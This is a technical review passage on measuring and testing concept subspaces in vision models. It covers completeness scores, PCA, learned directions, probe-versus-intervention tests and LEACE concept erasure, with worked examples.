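An ordinary probe ignores the rest of the network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that uses it. They split a model into a first part, which computes the activation $\phi(x)$, and a second part $h$, which turns it into class probabilities. For each part of an image, they take the dot products of the activation with $m$ concept vectors, set values below a threshold to zero and scale the result to unit length. A small trained network $g$ converts these concept scores $v(x)$ back into a full activation, and $h$ makes a prediction from it. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this detour with that of the original model:

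$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max h(\phi(x))\big] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\sup_g$ means the best result that any $g$ can achieve. If guessing gives 10 per cent, the model 90 per cent and the concept scores 74 per cent, completeness is 64/80 = 0.8. (Vielhaben and colleagues' measure of the same name is a share of the classifier's weight vector and doesn't involve accuracy.)

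*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a closed form for a simple case. If the concept $c$ and the model's prediction $h$ can each be only −1 or +1, the best accuracy in predicting $h$ from $c$ is

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h \mid c = \ell]\big| \cdot P(c = \ell)$$

Suppose a concept is present in half the images, and the model predicts +1 for 90 per cent of the images with it and −1 for the rest, while for images without it the model predicts +1 for 30 per cent. The average prediction is then 0.8 with the concept and −0.4 without it, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. This matches the result of guessing that the model predicts +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

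Some concepts are useful only in combination. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the model's output depends on whether an odd or even number of $m$ independent concepts is present. Completeness stays at zero until the last concept is added, when it rises to one. An accuracy curve could in principle show the same jump, but only with a non-linear classifier, because a linear probe can't detect such a combination.

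### When principal components maximise completeness

Yeh and colleagues proved that the first $m$ principal components maximise a version of the score that uses squared error in place of accuracy. The proof needs five conditions:

- each image has a single activation vector;
- the concept scores are plain dot products, without a threshold;
- $g$ is linear;
- $h$ is an isometry, which means that it preserves all distances;
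- the model gives every image a probability of exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Given these conditions, the proof is short. PCA minimises the squared distance between activations and their projections. If $h$ preserves distances, PCA also minimises the squared distance between the original and the new outputs. Since the original outputs equal the labels, the new outputs are as close to the labels as possible.

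A researcher can satisfy the first three conditions in a vision transformer by using the class token, leaving out the threshold and choosing a linear $g$, but the isometry condition fails. A vision transformer normalises its final activation before classifying it, so doubling an activation moves it a long way but leaves the output almost unchanged. Using the normalised activation instead doesn't help if it has more coordinates than the model has classes. With 768 coordinates and ten classes, the activation can move in at least 758 independent directions without changing any class score.

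The condition on outputs fails as well. Class probabilities usually come from a softmax function, which never gives exactly 0 or 1, and real models also make mistakes. DINOv2 has no class output of its own, so the researcher would have to add a classifier before the condition could apply.

The last two conditions together are strict. If all images of a class have the same output and $h$ preserves distances, they must also have the same activation. The activations therefore form one point per class, with every pair of points equally far apart, so the theorem describes complete neural collapse. If the classes are also equally common, all $C - 1$ components have the same variance, and variance gives no basis for ranking them.

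Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions extremely stringent and don't recommend PCA on this basis. When the assumptions fail, principal components may still identify concepts well in a vision transformer, but this isn't guaranteed, so a researcher has to measure it.

In their own experiments, PCA did worse than concept vectors trained for completeness. One test used images of up to 15 coloured shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at the image patches closest to each concept vector and named the shape the patches had in common. They recovered 3.9 of the five shapes on average from principal components and all five from the trained vectors. For one component, all ten patches contained two shapes. The trained vectors also had higher completeness on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, but that test used Inception-V3, a convolutional network, so it doesn't show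 how large the difference would be in a vision transformer.

### Directions learned from example images

In *Show Me Examples*, Stracke, Bauer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a concept's directions from a few images that indicate the concept, such as photographs of animals. The network outputs four directions in a 256-dimensional space. The system projects a new image's embedding onto these directions and gives the result to an image generator. If the directions identify the concept, the generated pictures should match the new image in that concept while varying in other ways.

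One test used simple drawings that varied in shape, size, position and colour, with five to ten values for each concept. The generated pictures kept the right value of the chosen concept 91 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The other concepts varied almost freely, with an average entropy of 1.88, where 2.01 would mean complete randomness. The four directions therefore held little information beyond the chosen concept. When the example images shared two concepts, the generated pictures kept both values 91 per cent of the time.

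Stracke and colleagues then compared the learned directions with PCA and LDA on ImageNet photographs. They used an image encoder that started from DINOv2's weights, followed by a learned linear layer, and averaged the results over concepts from different levels of a class hierarchy. Their measure of class separation was the trace ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_B)}{\mathrm{tr}(S_W)}$$

which divides the total spread between classes by the total spread within them. They report that the learned directions separated classes about as well as LDA did, but with about a tenth as many example images.

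The network had already trained on many sets of ImageNet images grouped by the same hierarchy, so the small number of examples doesn't mean that the method needs little supervision. PCA and LDA started from scratch for each concept. They also used the output of the learned method's linear layer, and that output may have suited the learned directions better.

The trace ratio can also change greatly while a probe's accuracy barely changes. In the nuisance example, $J$ is 0.25/9.01, or about 0.03, for the full activation and 25 for the concept axis alone. A probe is almost perfectly accurate on both, because it can ignore the nuisance axis. A higher trace ratio may therefore mean only that a subspace leaves out unrelated variation, which makes the concept easier to isolate but adds no information about it.

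A second comparison measured how accurately the system sorted new bird images into five classes after seeing one example of each, using a subspace defined by five random bird photographs. The learned directions reached 72.28 per cent and four principal components of DINO features reached 71.78 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Stracke and colleagues give no margin of error for the half-point difference. If the two methods made independent errors, the difference would exceed two standard errors only with about 65,000 or more test predictions.

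The PCA result is also weak evidence about leading components. Five vectors span at most four dimensions around their mean, so if PCA received one vector per photograph, four components kept all the variation among them. In that case, the test compared the learned directions with the whole span of five bird images and discarded nothing by variance.

### Agreement with human similarity judgements

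A subspace can also preserve which concepts resemble each other. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by rebuilding activations from their first 1 to 50 principal components. Their human data came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out.

Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's activations over the pictures of each object concept, such as "gorilla" or "engine". For every pair among 1,484 concepts, they measured dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between the two average vectors. They did the same with a 66-dimensional description of the human judgements. The agreement score is the rank correlation between the two lists of about 1.1 million dissimilarities.

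Mehta and Bonner compared a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes with one trained on 64 broad groups of images. They formed the groups by splitting the images at the median of each leading principal component of an existing model, so six components give 2⁶ = 64 groups. When three or more components were kept, the network trained on broad groups agreed better with people. They conclude that coarse training arranges concepts differently, and that truncating the activations of the 1,000-class network can't reproduce this arrangement.

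The curves don't show how many components a vision transformer needs, because both networks in this test were convolutional, in the style of AlexNet, an early image classifier. A vision transformer only supplied the activations that defined the 64 groups. Elsewhere in the study, Mehta and Bonner trained vision transformers on broad groups. These also agreed better with human judgements than a 1,000-class version, but Mehta and Bonner didn't rebuild the transformers' activations from a few components.

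The design also limits what the curves show about the 1,000-class network. For both networks, Mehta and Bonner used the layer that worked best for the coarsely trained one, which may have put the 1,000-class network at a disadvantage. They also computed the components from the same activations they evaluated. This matters less than it would for a probe, because PCA didn't use the human judgements, but new objects could give different curves.

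The score measures overall similarity, not whether a probe can read a particular concept. Because it weights every coordinate equally, high-variance directions dominate it. In the nuisance example, dropping the concept axis would barely change most distances but would remove everything a probe needs to detect the concept. The curve can therefore level off after a few components even if those components have lost a specific concept.

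### Available information and used information

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) describes linear probe accuracy as a measure of the class information already encoded in a representation. But the researcher learns the probe's weights from labels, and those weights are not part of the network. The network's later layers may use the probe's direction, use a different one that carries the same information, or not use the concept at all.

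A probe can succeed by reading information that was already in the image. Average brightness, for example, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe can read it from the raw pixels. A probe may also succeed on an untrained copy of the model if enough of this information passes through, so the untrained copy is also a useful comparison here. Even if a probe does better on the trained model, the model may not use what it has learned to encode.

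The completeness score comes closer to measuring whether the model uses a concept, because the model's own later layers make the prediction. But $g$, which Yeh and colleagues implemented as a network with 500 hidden units, can exploit correlations in the images. Suppose a model recognises cows by their shape, and every cow in the collection stands on grass but no other animal does. Given only a concept score for grass, $g$ can learn to produce a typical cow activation when the score is high. The later layers then classify the cow images correctly and completeness is high, although the model never relied on the grass. To test whether the model relies on grass, a researcher has to remove the grass direction from its activations and check whether it still recognises the cows.

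## Testing whether the model relies on the kept components

A researcher can test whether a model uses a concept by changing the activations at one layer and letting the model's later layers compute the output.

### Keeping or removing components

Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept subspace, and let $P = VV^\top$ be the projection onto it. The researcher also needs a vector $r$ to supply values for whatever is taken out. The two interventions are

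$$h_{\text{keep}} = P h + (I - P)\, r, \qquad h_{\text{remove}} = (I - P)\, h + P r$$

The first test keeps only the concept components, which are sufficient if the model still gives its original output. The second test removes them and leaves everything else. If the model then fails to give that output, the components are necessary. When $r$ is the mean activation, $h_{\text{keep}}$ is the usual PCA projection.

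Components can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a network stores the same information twice. Conversely, if a model recognises a bicycle only when it detects both wheels and handlebars, and each has its own component, the wheel component is necessary but not sufficient.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies both tests to a model that answers questions about images. To test necessity, it replaces the concept components in the run on the original image with those from a run on a grey image. To test sufficiency, it puts the original components into the grey-image run and checks whether the answer becomes correct. It also counts how many examples pass both tests, which can't be calculated from the separate pass rates. If 60 per cent pass each test, between 20 and 60 per cent could pass both.

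### What to put in place of the removed part

The simplest replacement is zero. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests sufficiency this way, by replacing $h$ with $Ph$. But zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. If a component ranges from 9.5 to 10.5 across real images, setting it to zero shifts it by about ten times its range. The model could fail because of that shift even if it doesn't use the differences in the component's value between images.

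The mean avoids this problem but can fall far from any data. In the earlier example with two classes centred at −0.5 and +0.5, the mean is 0, five standard deviations from either class. For light directions on a circle, the mean is the centre, where there are no data points.

A value from another image is realistic by itself, though it may not fit the rest of the activation. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces whole patch tokens with those from the same row, column and layer of another image. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) makes a smaller change. It removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction for concept A and adds a vector of the same strength along the direction for concept B:

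$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\, v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\, v_B$$

Normalisation complicates all these choices. If the kept components account for 4 per cent of an activation's squared length and the rest is set to zero, the next normalisation enlarges them about fivefold. Later layers then receive a much stronger version of the concept than any real image produces.

In a vision transformer, the researcher must also choose which tokens to change. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that no single token holds all the information about an object, so it defines its altered inputs by the outline of the whole object. Changing every token at one layer, including the class token and any registers, blocks every route through the chosen subspace, because later layers receive only these tokens.

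Swapping components can also make a subspace look important when the model doesn't use it. Suppose coordinate $a$ is 1 for light from the right and −1 for light from the left, but later layers don't use it. Coordinate $b$ is 0 for every image, but changing it would change the output. Copying the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a right-lit image to a left-lit one changes $(a, b)$ from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The output changes only because $b$ has moved to a value it never takes on real images.

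*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) warns of such illusions and recommends making the same swap in the complementary space and in other subspaces of the same dimension. In a similar comparison, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing the units linked to a concept lowered the accuracy of transformer-based vision models by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points.

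The researcher should also measure side effects. If removing "grass" makes a model worse at recognising cows, the removal may also have damaged information about colour or texture. The researcher can check how specific the removal was by running probes for other concepts and measuring the model's accuracy on images without grass.

### Twenty-five directions that pass one test and fail the other

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran both kinds of test on a vision transformer. For each class, a language model proposed 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scored how well each phrase matched copies of the image in which a red circle marked different places. The resulting maps became fixed coefficients $S$, and the method looked for 25 directions $W$ that best rebuilt the patch activations $A$:

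$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - S W^\top \rVert^2$$

Unlike principal components, these directions needn't be perpendicular and can't contain negative numbers, and the phrases determine where each one should be active. The test can still show whether the model relies on a small set of directions.

The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added, and the deletion score measures how much it degrades as they are removed. High scores are meant to show that these concepts are sufficient and necessary for the prediction, respectively. The table compares the vision transformer with two convolutional networks. Accuracy is the share of predictions that stay the same after the activations are rebuilt from 25 directions.

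| Model and directions | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, with phrases | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ResNet34, without phrases | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, skin lesions, with phrases | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| ViT-B/16, with phrases | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Akash and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on 500 ImageNet classes. They decomposed the 14 × 14 patch tokens, each with 768 coordinates, just before the last layer, then ran that layer, the final normalisation and the classifier. They left the class token unchanged.

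The concept maps were also poorly localised. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Some concepts of colour or texture, such as a banana's "yellow peel", matched the right area. Akash and colleagues consider the poor localisation the more telling of two reasons for the low deletion score. Diffuse maps cast doubt on the names of the directions, but they don't explain why deletion had so little effect, since removing a direction that is active across the whole image should, if anything, do more damage.

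The other reason they give is that the class token still carries information from the original image. This is plausible because the classifier reads only the class token, and with one layer left, the patch tokens can affect it only through a single attention step. If the class token already identifies the object, changing the patches may make little difference.

The scores also fit this explanation closely. If insertion is the average accuracy while concepts are added, and deletion is the average loss of accuracy while they are removed, then a model that kept 98 per cent of its predictions whatever happened to the patches would score 0.98 on insertion and 0.02 on deletion.

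The method uses only non-negative numbers. ResNet34's activations are never negative, but a vision transformer's patch tokens contain many negative coordinates, which sums of non-negative directions can't reproduce. Akash and colleagues report that they applied the method without modification. If the predictions changed little despite such a crude reconstruction, that is another hint that the last layer probably used little information from the patches.

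Redundancy within the patch tokens could also contribute, because the same information may be available to the model outside the 25 directions. The skin-lesion result shows that insertion can be high and deletion low even without a class token. The named concepts in that case mostly covered the edge of the lesion, so removing them left the evidence in its interior.

Four further runs would separate these explanations. "Average" here means the average over images of all classes.

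| Class token | Patch tokens | What correct predictions would show |
|---|---|---|
| original | average | the class token is enough by itself |
| average | original | the patch tokens are enough by themselves |
| average | only the 25 directions | the 25 directions are enough |
| average | everything except the 25 directions | the patch tokens also hold the class elsewhere |

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses a similar design on a language model that keeps several parallel streams of vectors. The experiment sets two streams to zero, restores one and measures how much the output recovers. If restoring either stream alone is enough to recover the output, the two are redundant.

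Copies can also arise because later parts of a network include the results of earlier parts in their own output. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small transformers trained to sort numbers. In 12 of 13 models, accuracy didn't fall when the second attention layer received only the output of the first MLP, which contained what the first attention layer had computed.

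The ViT-B/16 result doesn't support the claim that 25 directions are sufficient, because insertion used the same unchanged class token as deletion. The prediction may therefore have been correct before any concept was inserted. A sufficiency test is informative only if the model fails when none of the components are present.

### Depth and surface direction in self-supervised models

In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that encode the distance from the camera to each part of a scene. They compared the Large versions of DINOv2, MAE and iBOT on photographs of indoor scenes with measured depths. iBOT combines DINO-style training with predicting hidden patches.

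They first trained a linear probe to score 256 ranges of depth for each patch, using activations from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 side by side (4,096 coordinates in all). They then decomposed the probe's weights:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The probe's scores respond most strongly to the directions given by the first $k$ columns of $V$. Zhou and colleagues kept only these directions, with $k$ from 8 to 128, and passed the result to the same probe without retraining it. In the removal test, they subtracted these directions instead. They also tried random $k$-dimensional subspaces.

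The table gives the share of depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth with all directions available. The second decoder is non-linear but still handles each patch separately, and the third combines information from many patches.

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear, one patch at a time | Combining patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
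| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

MAE reached more than 98 per cent of its linear accuracy with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. But at 98 per cent of MAE's linear accuracy, only about 59 per cent of depth estimates were correct, so its smaller count mainly reflects how little depth information the probe could read. DINOv2's depth maps showed the layout of a room with just eight directions, while MAE's needed at least 64 to show the outlines of objects.

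When Zhou and colleagues removed the top directions or used random ones instead, accuracy fell below 18 per cent in all three models. They conclude that the top directions hold almost all the depth information that a linear probe can read. But they did not retrain the probe, so the test shows only that this particular probe relies on those directions. Removing the directions it responds to most strongly is bound to impair it, and a new probe might still find depth information in the remaining ones. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps only about 1.6 per cent of the squared length of a typical 4,096-dimensional vector, so a probe trained on full activations receives very little of its usual input.

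When Zhou and colleagues trained the DINOv2 probe from three random starting points, the top 16 directions were nearly the same each time (similarity above 0.93), but the similarity was low for sets of 64 or more. The later directions evidently depend on how the probe was trained, so 64 isn't a reliable dimension for depth in DINOv2.

The number of directions needed also varied by layer. Up to layer 11 of DINOv2, eight directions did nearly as well as the full activation at the same layer, but from about layer 12 they fell behind. In MAE and iBOT, restricting the probe to eight directions reduced accuracy at most layers. With 64 directions, accuracy stayed close to that of the full linear probe at nearly every layer in all three models.

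The best layer depended on the task. DINOv2's probes were most accurate at layer 18 for surface normals (the direction each surface faces), at layer 21 for depth and at layer 24 for labelling objects. Accuracy for surface normals also peaked early in MAE and iBOT, but the peaks for depth and object labels were less clearly separated.

In all of these interventions, the altered activations went straight to the probe, skipping the model's remaining layers, so the results don't show whether the vision transformer relies on the depth directions. To test that, a researcher could keep only those directions at layer 12, run layers 13 to 24 and measure how accurately depth can still be estimated from the final activations.

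### Erasing a concept from every linear probe

A removal test is hard to interpret if some of the concept remains. To address this, iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until a new probe can no longer detect the concept. This can take many rounds and remove much more than the concept.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a single step is enough. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation:

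$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{class } i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every } i$$

One half of the proof is short. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation, so classes with the same average activation also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing the probe's scores with that shared average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

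We can therefore erase a concept by removing only the differences between the class averages. As with concept factors, the averages of $c$ classes differ in at most $c - 1$ directions, so removing $c - 1$ directions is always enough. Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, using 18 parts of speech as the classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 over 20 rounds, after which a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

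LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens the activation with $W$, projects it onto the directions in which the whitened class averages differ, and undoes the whitening with $W^{+}$. It then subtracts the result from the original activation.

A two-class example, similar to one Belrose and colleagues use, shows why the whitening helps. Let $z$ be +1 for light from the right and −1 for light from the left, and let $b$ be +1 for a bright background and −1 for a dark one. $z$ and $b$ are independent, and the activation is $(b,\, b + z)$.

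The class averages are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so they differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero erases the light but changes the activation by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead turns the activation into $(b, b)$, which removes $z$ but keeps the background's contribution, so the average squared change is only 1.

Iterative nullspace projection does worse here. The best probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives $z$ exactly. Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the coordinates, $2b + z$. The sum is 3 or −1 for light from the right and 1 or −3 for light from the left, so a probe with a threshold at −2 is still right 75 per cent of the time. A second round removes this remaining direction, which also removes the background.

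### Erasing and representing take different numbers

Erasing a concept can take fewer directions than representing it. On the circle of light directions, the averages for "left" and "right" differ only along the horizontal axis. Removing that axis erases the left/right distinction, but representing the full angle takes two components.

The number of components that must be removed to erase a concept can even be zero. Suppose activations without the concept lie at the centre of a circle and those with it lie evenly around the edge. Both groups have the same average, so linear probes already fail. Representing the points still takes two components, and a non-linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly by their distance from the centre.

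Erasing a concept can also require removing more directions than are needed to represent it approximately. In OpenCLIP, one component explained 95 per cent of the variance among the averages for six dSprites sizes. Erasing size completely could require removing all five directions along which those averages vary, because a probe may still be able to detect size from the small differences in the other four.

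Belrose and colleagues tested whether BERT relies on part-of-speech information by erasing it from one layer at a time and running the remaining layers. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although previous research had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. With iterative nullspace projection, the effect was largest at layer 6, but the removal of hundreds of dimensions could have caused that result.

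They also erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer in turn, fitting each eraser after applying the previous ones. In LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. A method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

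### Erasure in vision transformers

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the final 768-dimensional embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The concepts were two-valued face attributes, such as whether a person is smiling, so each erasure removed one dimension. The study used AUROC to measure how well new classifiers could recover the attribute. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to an image with the attribute than to one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

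On new images, linear classifiers reached only 0.538 to 0.554, averaged over the attributes tested. These scores stayed slightly above 0.5 because the class averages came from a limited sample. Small non-linear networks still reached 0.863 to 0.903, so removing one direction had made the attributes nearly undetectable by linear classifiers without removing most of the information. A vision transformer's later layers are also non-linear and could use what remains. If the output doesn't change after linear erasure at a middle layer, the model may therefore still rely on the concept. He and colleagues erased attributes only from final embeddings, so their results measure the information available to new classifiers, not the model's reliance on it.

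They also measured a serious side effect on chest X-rays, using RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images. Erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube reduced a linear probe's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, but reduced a non-linear classifier's AUROC only from 0.918 to 0.897.

The two properties are closely related. About 88 per cent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. If a collapsed lung raises a linear score by $d$, this difference alone makes the average score $0.88d - 0.11d = 0.77d$ higher for images with a tube than for those without. Erasure has to make the averages equal. If it does so by shifting the scores of all images with a tube by the same amount, a collapsed lung with a tube scores only $0.23d$ above a healthy lung without one.

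He and colleagues then modified LEACE to remove the differences between images with and without a tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This removes up to two directions instead of one, but the linear probe's AUROC recovered to 0.865. Within the two patient groups, the tube remained about as detectable as after ordinary LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.767 compared with 0.771.
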